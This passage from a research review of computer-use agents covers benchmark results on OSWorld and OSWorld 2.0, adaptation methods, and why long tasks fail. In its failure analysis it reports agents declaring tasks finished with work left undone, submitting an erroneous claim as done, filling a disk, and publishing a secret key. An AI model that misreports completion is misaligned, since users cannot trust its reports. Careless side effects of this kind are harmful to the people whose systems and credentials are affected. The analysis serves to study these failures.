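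In a new app, the agent attempts practice tasks with different versions of the notes. Another model compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and proposes a revision, which is tested against the existing versions in later attempts. The same attempts train the correction to the parameters. Each attempt is scored only against others at the same task with the same notes, so that the model isn't credited for a success that was due to better notes.

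On Gu and colleagues' unseen apps, the starting model completed 27.1% of the test tasks. Adapting only the parameters raised this to 37.5%, adapting only the notes to 35.0%, and adapting both to 45.0%. Guo and colleagues then set up a harder test with 13 new apps, in which the practice and test tasks came from different templates.

| What adapts | All 13 apps | 6 apps of a familiar category | 7 apps of a new category |
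|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Parameters only | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Notes only | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Both | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Adaptation added 23 points in apps from a familiar category, meaning that the agent had earlier practised in another app of the same type, as classified by Google's app store. In the other seven apps it added five points, or two to three tasks out of about 51. The agent therefore seems to carry over knowledge of how a kind of application works more than a general ability to learn any application. The apps in new categories may also be harder, because the starting model did much worse on them too.

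Parameter training also needs at least one success to learn from. In Chrome, the first success came in the twelfth round, with a revised set of notes. Guo and colleagues report that one app takes nine to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. Their method also needs a program that scores each attempt and a copy of the app that can be reset after a mistake.

### Skills from tutorials

In *TutorialGUI*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the tutorials that people often use to learn unfamiliar software, without changing the agents' parameters. They tested this on 169 tasks in six scientific programs: KAlgebra for algebra, ChimeraX for molecules, GRASS GIS for maps, Celestia for astronomy, TeXstudio for documents and the theorem prover Lean 4.

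A VLM first reads the official tutorials and extracts knowledge cards, which explain concepts and functions, and skills, which describe procedures. Each skill has a goal, preconditions, parameters, steps and expected effects. A skill for plotting a function in KAlgebra, for example, has the function as its parameter, so it works for both $\ln(x)$ and $\sin(2x)$.

Tutorials written for people leave out steps that seem obvious. In a stage called Replay, an agent therefore carries out each procedure in the real program, fills in the missing steps and keeps the skill only if a checker finds the expected effects. In a further stage, Exploration, the system looks for related skills that the tutorials don't cover. For example, after verifying a skill that makes a molecule's surface solid, it might try adjusting the surface's transparency or using a dotted style. These skills must also pass Replay.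 Exploration increased the number of verified skills from 467 to 997. For each test task, the agent chooses at most two skills and one card to read.

The average gain over three models was 19.45 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 19.9% to 48.2%, Kimi K2.5 from 9.2% to 24.3% and Qwen 3.8 Max from 30.4% to 45.3%. The gains varied a great deal between programs, as GPT-5.5's results show:

| Material available to GPT-5.5 | KAlgebra | GRASS GIS | Lean 4 | Mean of six programs |
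|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 19.9% |
| Cards and unchecked skills | 57.0% | 6.9% | 3.9% | 25.9% |
| Cards and skills after Replay | 59.1% | 8.8% | 3.9% | 29.9% |
| Cards and skills after Exploration | 80.7% | 49.0% | 7.7% | 48.2% |

The procedures taken directly from the tutorials helped a lot in KAlgebra but hurt performance in GRASS GIS. Nearly two thirds of the overall gain came with Exploration, so trying things out in the program helped much more than reading the manual, although the manual supplied the starting points. In Lean 4 the material made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues mention task difficulty, the model's ability in the field and tutorial quality as possible reasons, but their experiment can't separate these.

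Training can achieve as much as the tutorial material, or more. ScaleCUA, an agent with nine billion parameters, has a published average of 55.2% on the same six programs, though under a different test procedure. GPT-5.5 with the tutorial material did better on KAlgebra, ChimeraX and GRASS GIS.

The large gains from notes and practice in particular programs are evidence against the strong claim that one learned policy can serve every interface, because an agent that could already operate any interface would gain little from them. TutorialGUI also supports a weaker form of the claim. The same library improved three different models without changing their parameters, so much of what they lacked was knowledge that text and pictures could supply. Their ability to operate menus, buttons and dialogs carried over well enough for them to use that knowledge.

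Like agents, people need a tutorial the first time they open ChimeraX. OS-Omni allows a fairer comparison between the two because most of its tasks are everyday activities such as mail, calendars and shopping. People without special preparation did these about equally well on every system, while the agents' performance varied between systems.

The methods for closing the gap also depend on resources that much software lacks. TutorialGUI needs good official documentation, and CoAdapt-GUI needs a resettable copy of the program and a way to score attempts. Popular applications may have all of these, but the less common software that OpenAI hopes to reach through the screen is less likely to. An insurer's in-house claims system, for example, is unlikely to have a public tutorial or a scoring script.

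## Why long tasks fail

Agents can fail because the software is unfamiliar or because the task is long, and length matters even in programs they operate well. The clearest evidence comes from OSWorld, its repaired version OSWorld-Verified (2025) and its much longer successor OSWorld 2.0 (2026). XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, led the work on all three.

### From 12% to 86% on short tasks

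In 2024, the best model scored 12.2% on OSWorld and people scored 72.4%. In August 2026, the best score was 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified. That score comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps, and Yutori copied it from the OSWorld team's official workbook. For models with several runs in the workbook, the standard deviation between runs is as high as 2.2 points.

The OSWorld test itself changed in between. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and some scoring scripts rejected valid solutions. For example, when asked to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, a user might reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone.

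Even unchanged models scored higher after the repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (100 steps) rose from 28.0% to 35.6%, and UI-TARS-72B (50 steps) from 24.6% to 25.8%. The team had also rebuilt the software that runs the agents, so the corrected tasks may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a few points of the rise from 12% to 86% come from a better test rather than better agents.

Epoch AI reviewed every task and found most of them realistic but simple. The median task takes six clicks, key presses or text entries, and only 5% take more than 50. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts, so a higher score may reflect better coding rather than better use of the interface.

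Many instructions are also ambiguous. One asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, the centre and the left. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers could not tell whether to move the box or the text inside it, while the other thought the meaning was fairly clear. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and the benchmark's maintainers have kept editing instructions since the repair, so scores from different months may not be fully comparable. Xie and colleagues also allow evaluators to leave out eight of the 369 tasks.

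*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). On OSWorld, this was true of ten of the 57 failures, mostly because the scripts had rejected valid solutions. The audit did not examine recorded successes, where scoring errors credit agents with tasks they failed. Epoch AI gives the example of a user who wants to "zoom out a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260% zoom. The script accepts any smaller value, even an unreadable 10%.

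Broken benchmark tasks matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5 both scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified, but Opus 5 completed about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0.

### Tasks that take a person more than an hour

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about an hour and a half, compared with two minutes in the original. The benchmark uses its own copies of 31 websites, including e-mail, banking and team chat, so that pages stay the same between runs. In ten tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In six, the agent should notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user.

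One task is to claim back the cost of a conference trip and a talk at Stanford. *OSWorld 2.0* traces a run that took 493 steps in five applications:

- At step 9, the agent read the reimbursement policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense.
- It then opened receipts in the mailbox. One of them listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total that belongs on the form.
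- At step 139, it looked up the employee number and cost centre in an earlier claim, because neither appears in the instruction or the e-mails.
- At step 249, it compared the receipts with the bank records.
- At step 274, it ran a Python script to build three attachments.
- At step 492, it submitted the claim.

The claim went through, but the agent had entered some daily allowance details wrongly and left a few images out of the attachments.

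A program checks each finished task against about 27 checkpoints on average. Let $c_j$ be 1 if checkpoint $j$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Then

$$\text{partial credit} = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad \text{full completion} = \prod_j c_j$$

The reimbursement run scored 0.76 for partial credit and 0 for full completion, the measure Epoch AI uses in its chart of the benchmark.

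At publication in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6% of tasks. This result is the baseline in the StateAct comparison. A higher step limit did not always help. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 4.6% at 150 steps, 13.0% at 300 and 13.9% at 500.

Scores have since risen quickly. These are selected entries from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in early December 2026, all with 500 steps:

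| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33 | 77.67 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.25 | 69.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34 | 62.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

Opus 5's top score of 44.33% is uncertain. The leaderboard also lists a score of 31.43% for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with no explanation for the difference. No whole number of completed tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does, so the run probably left 11 tasks unscored. Counting all 11 as failures would lower the score to 39.8%, still nearly double that of Opus 4.8.

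The leaderboard does not include two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They scored 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional tasks. Agents' Last Exam is a weaker measure of GUI skill because graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks.

### How small errors add up

An agent is more likely to fail on a longer task because it has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, independently, and never repairs a mistake, it succeeds with probability $P = p^{\,n}$. At 99% reliability per step, a 30-step task succeeds 74% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time.

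Claude Opus 4.7's scores roughly fit this pattern. It completed 78.0% of OSWorld-Verified, where agents take about 30 steps per task, which implies 99.2% reliability per step. On OSWorld 2.0, it averaged 318 actions per task and completed 13.9%, which implies 99.4%. So a model with about the same reliability per step can score much lower on a test with longer tasks.

Recovery changes the result a great deal. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the formula becomes

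$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^{n}$$

With $p$ still at 99%, repairing half of all mistakes raises the success rate on a 300-step task from 5% to 22%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 74%, the same as for a 30-step task without repairs.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, but the results by task length in *OSWorld 2.0* don't support that. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in full, grouped by how long a person would need to do them.

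| Model | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | Over 163 min (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

At a constant error rate, a model that completes 24% of half-hour tasks would complete $0.24^4$, or about 0.3%, of two-hour tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 16.7% of the tasks in that range, so its success rate fell much more slowly than a constant error rate predicts. Its success rate was already low on the shortest tasks. The zeros in the last column come from only 17 tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would score zero on them about one time in six.

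Many of these tasks must therefore be hard for reasons other than length. *OSWorld 2.0* also groups its tasks by how difficult agents found them, based on average partial credit. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Some of these short tasks require quick reactions or a careful look at an edited video, which takes a person little effort.

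### Seeing, remembering, reasoning and checking

Long tasks fail in four broad ways. The agent may misread the screen or miss its target, lose information, choose the wrong plan, or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Three studies have counted failures in ways that can be roughly compared.

For *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled reports of 108 runs per model, including its own runs, and people verified the labels. The audit of mis-scored runs identified 122 genuine failures and labelled each only with the earliest mistake that made the run fail. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to label runs by GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. Except in the audit, a run could receive several labels, so the columns don't add up to 100.

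| Kind of failure | *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 (% of runs) | *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 (% of runs) | Audit (% of genuine failures) | Choi and colleagues (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 20.4 | 46.3 | 7.4 | 73.1 misread the screen, 27.5 missed the target |
| Remembering | no label | no label | 1.6 | no label |
| Reasoning | 48.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 82.6 |
| Checking | 83.3 | 79.6 | 39.3 | counted under reasoning |

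The figures depend heavily on the labelling rules. GPT-5.4-mini completed 18.3% of its tasks, so an 82.6% rate of reasoning failures means that practically every failed task received that label. A label applied this widely cannot explain why one run failed and another did not. Choi and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

The audit measured how well its judges agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

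$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

It is much easier to establish that an agent failed than why it failed. Two AI judges agreed on whether a failure was genuine in 92.7% of cases. Because most failures were genuine, they would have agreed in about 75% of cases by chance, and $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. For the cause of a failure, $\kappa$ was only 0.41. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's 150 verdicts and 13 of the other's.

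Seeing is the easiest of the four to measure, because a program can check whether a click lands inside the target's rectangle. It is harder to test when the target moves. In OSWorld 2.0's hotel-booking task, a pop-up drifts across the page. In one recorded run, the agent located the close button correctly in each screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the harness clicked. Locating the button more accurately would not fix this, though a faster model might.

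An agent can fail such a task for reasons other than the moving screen, or pass it without having to deal with that. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore checked whether each agent had faced the moving screen at all. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game that tests reaction speed, but it used a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so *OSWorld 2.0* classed the run as untested.

Memory failures are the hardest to count because the final form looks the same whether the agent's record of earlier steps omitted a detail or the agent had the detail in its input and didn't use it. The record can omit details when, for example, a harness discards old screenshots or condenses them into a summary. Keeping all 493 screenshots of the reimbursement run would take about a million tokens, at the 2,040 tokens Qwen3-VL uses for an ordinary screen. The audit attributed only two of its 122 failures to lost information,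 but its runs were short, so this is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

New information adds to what an agent has to track. In the OSWorld 2.0 purchase-order task, a manager's messages arrive while the agent is filling in the form. One raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. The agent has to see the message, remember which rows it filled in under the old rule and change them, but agents often kept to their first plan.

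Choi and colleagues tested giving the agent examples from other people's recorded tasks rather than a better record of its own. They first supplied whole screenshots, then only the part of each screenshot that changed after the recorded action. Their full system, AGMem, also limits the search to examples that match the current subtask. When a separate check flags a possible mistake, AGMem blocks the next action and supplies examples of recovery. The table gives percentages of the 316 OSWorld tasks.

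| Examples given to the agent | Completed | Reasoning failure | Misread screen | Did not find a hidden command | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Whole screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| AGMem | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Whole screenshots reduced misreadings slightly but made the agent worse at finding commands and hitting targets. A likely reason is that the useful part of an example, such as a small icon in a sidebar, is harder to pick out from a full screen. The small gain in completed tasks from whole screenshots could be due to chance, but AGMem's gain of about nine points is too large for that. AGMem did not help on a second benchmark, WebForge, where the agent completed one of 50 tasks with or without it.

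Reasoning failures include not knowing how a program or a profession works. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, an engineering design program, from a technical drawing. After 202 steps, it had produced a bracket that looked convincing but had the wrong diameter for its main cylinder, which earned 0.35 in partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the error to the agent losing track of the dimensions while writing its script, but the agent may have misread the drawing instead, and a single run can't settle which. An experiment could, by giving the agent a correct list of dimensions and checking whether the cylinder comes out right.

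Checking failures are the easiest to see. As the audit suggests, a program can search a record for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, although a slow page could look the same. This repetition was the largest cause of failure in the audit, accounting for 36 of the 122 cases. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

Repetition was also common on OSWorld 2.0, where the four models whose behaviour the researchers labelled kept retrying or rechecking without getting closer to a solution in 56% to 95% of their runs. In 75% to 83% of runs, they declared a task finished or gave up with important work left. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. That figure alone is weak evidence of a fault, since an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair. Together with the early stops, it suggests that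 agents miss many errors, which by the recovery formula greatly lowers the chance of success on a long task.

Poor checking can also cause damage outside the task. In one run, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. In another, an agent published a code repository containing a secret access key. The completion score may not reflect either mistake, so the team reports these side effects separately.

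### Is computer use solved?

There is a reasonable case that computer use is nearly solved for short tasks. The best agents now beat the 72% that people scored on the original OSWorld, and Epoch AI's error estimate suggests that little room is left above 90%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects scores on OSWorld 2.0 to rise in the same way. In July 2026, he wrote in his newsletter Import AI that scores on the original had risen from about 30% to about 75% in a year. The rise was smaller, because XLANG Lab had recorded 43.9% for the best general model and 60.8% for the best system of any design in July 2025. But Clark's forecast has held up so far, as the top score on OSWorld 2.0 has about doubled since June.

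Steelman Labs, which is building a rival kind of agent, called computer use "far from solved" in the same month. It argues that making models larger and giving them more tokens is a "dead end", because the agents still look at a screenshot, think and then act. Its evidence includes the 20.6% result on OSWorld 2.0 and a test called WebGames, whose short tasks require the reaction time and motor control of an ordinary website user. People complete more than 95% of these tasks, and models complete far fewer. Steelman Labs proposes having a large model plan and a small, fast model control the pointer.

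Later results weakened the "dead end" claim. Opus 5 doubled the best score within months while still using the ordinary cycle of observing and acting, with several actions per turn. The argument about moving screens still holds, because better planning doesn't stop a pop-up from moving. Steelman Labs is right that a high score on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that an agent can operate the interface, since agents often bypassed it. That matters for software that can only be operated through its interface, but much less to a user who only wants the room booked.

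The gap between partial credit and full completion may be the more useful figure for someone who wants to hand over an afternoon's work. Opus 5 earned 78% of the available credit but finished fewer than half of the tasks. If an agent prepares a reimbursement claim with one wrong allowance and two missing receipts, then reports the job as done, the user has to find the errors with no hint of where to look.
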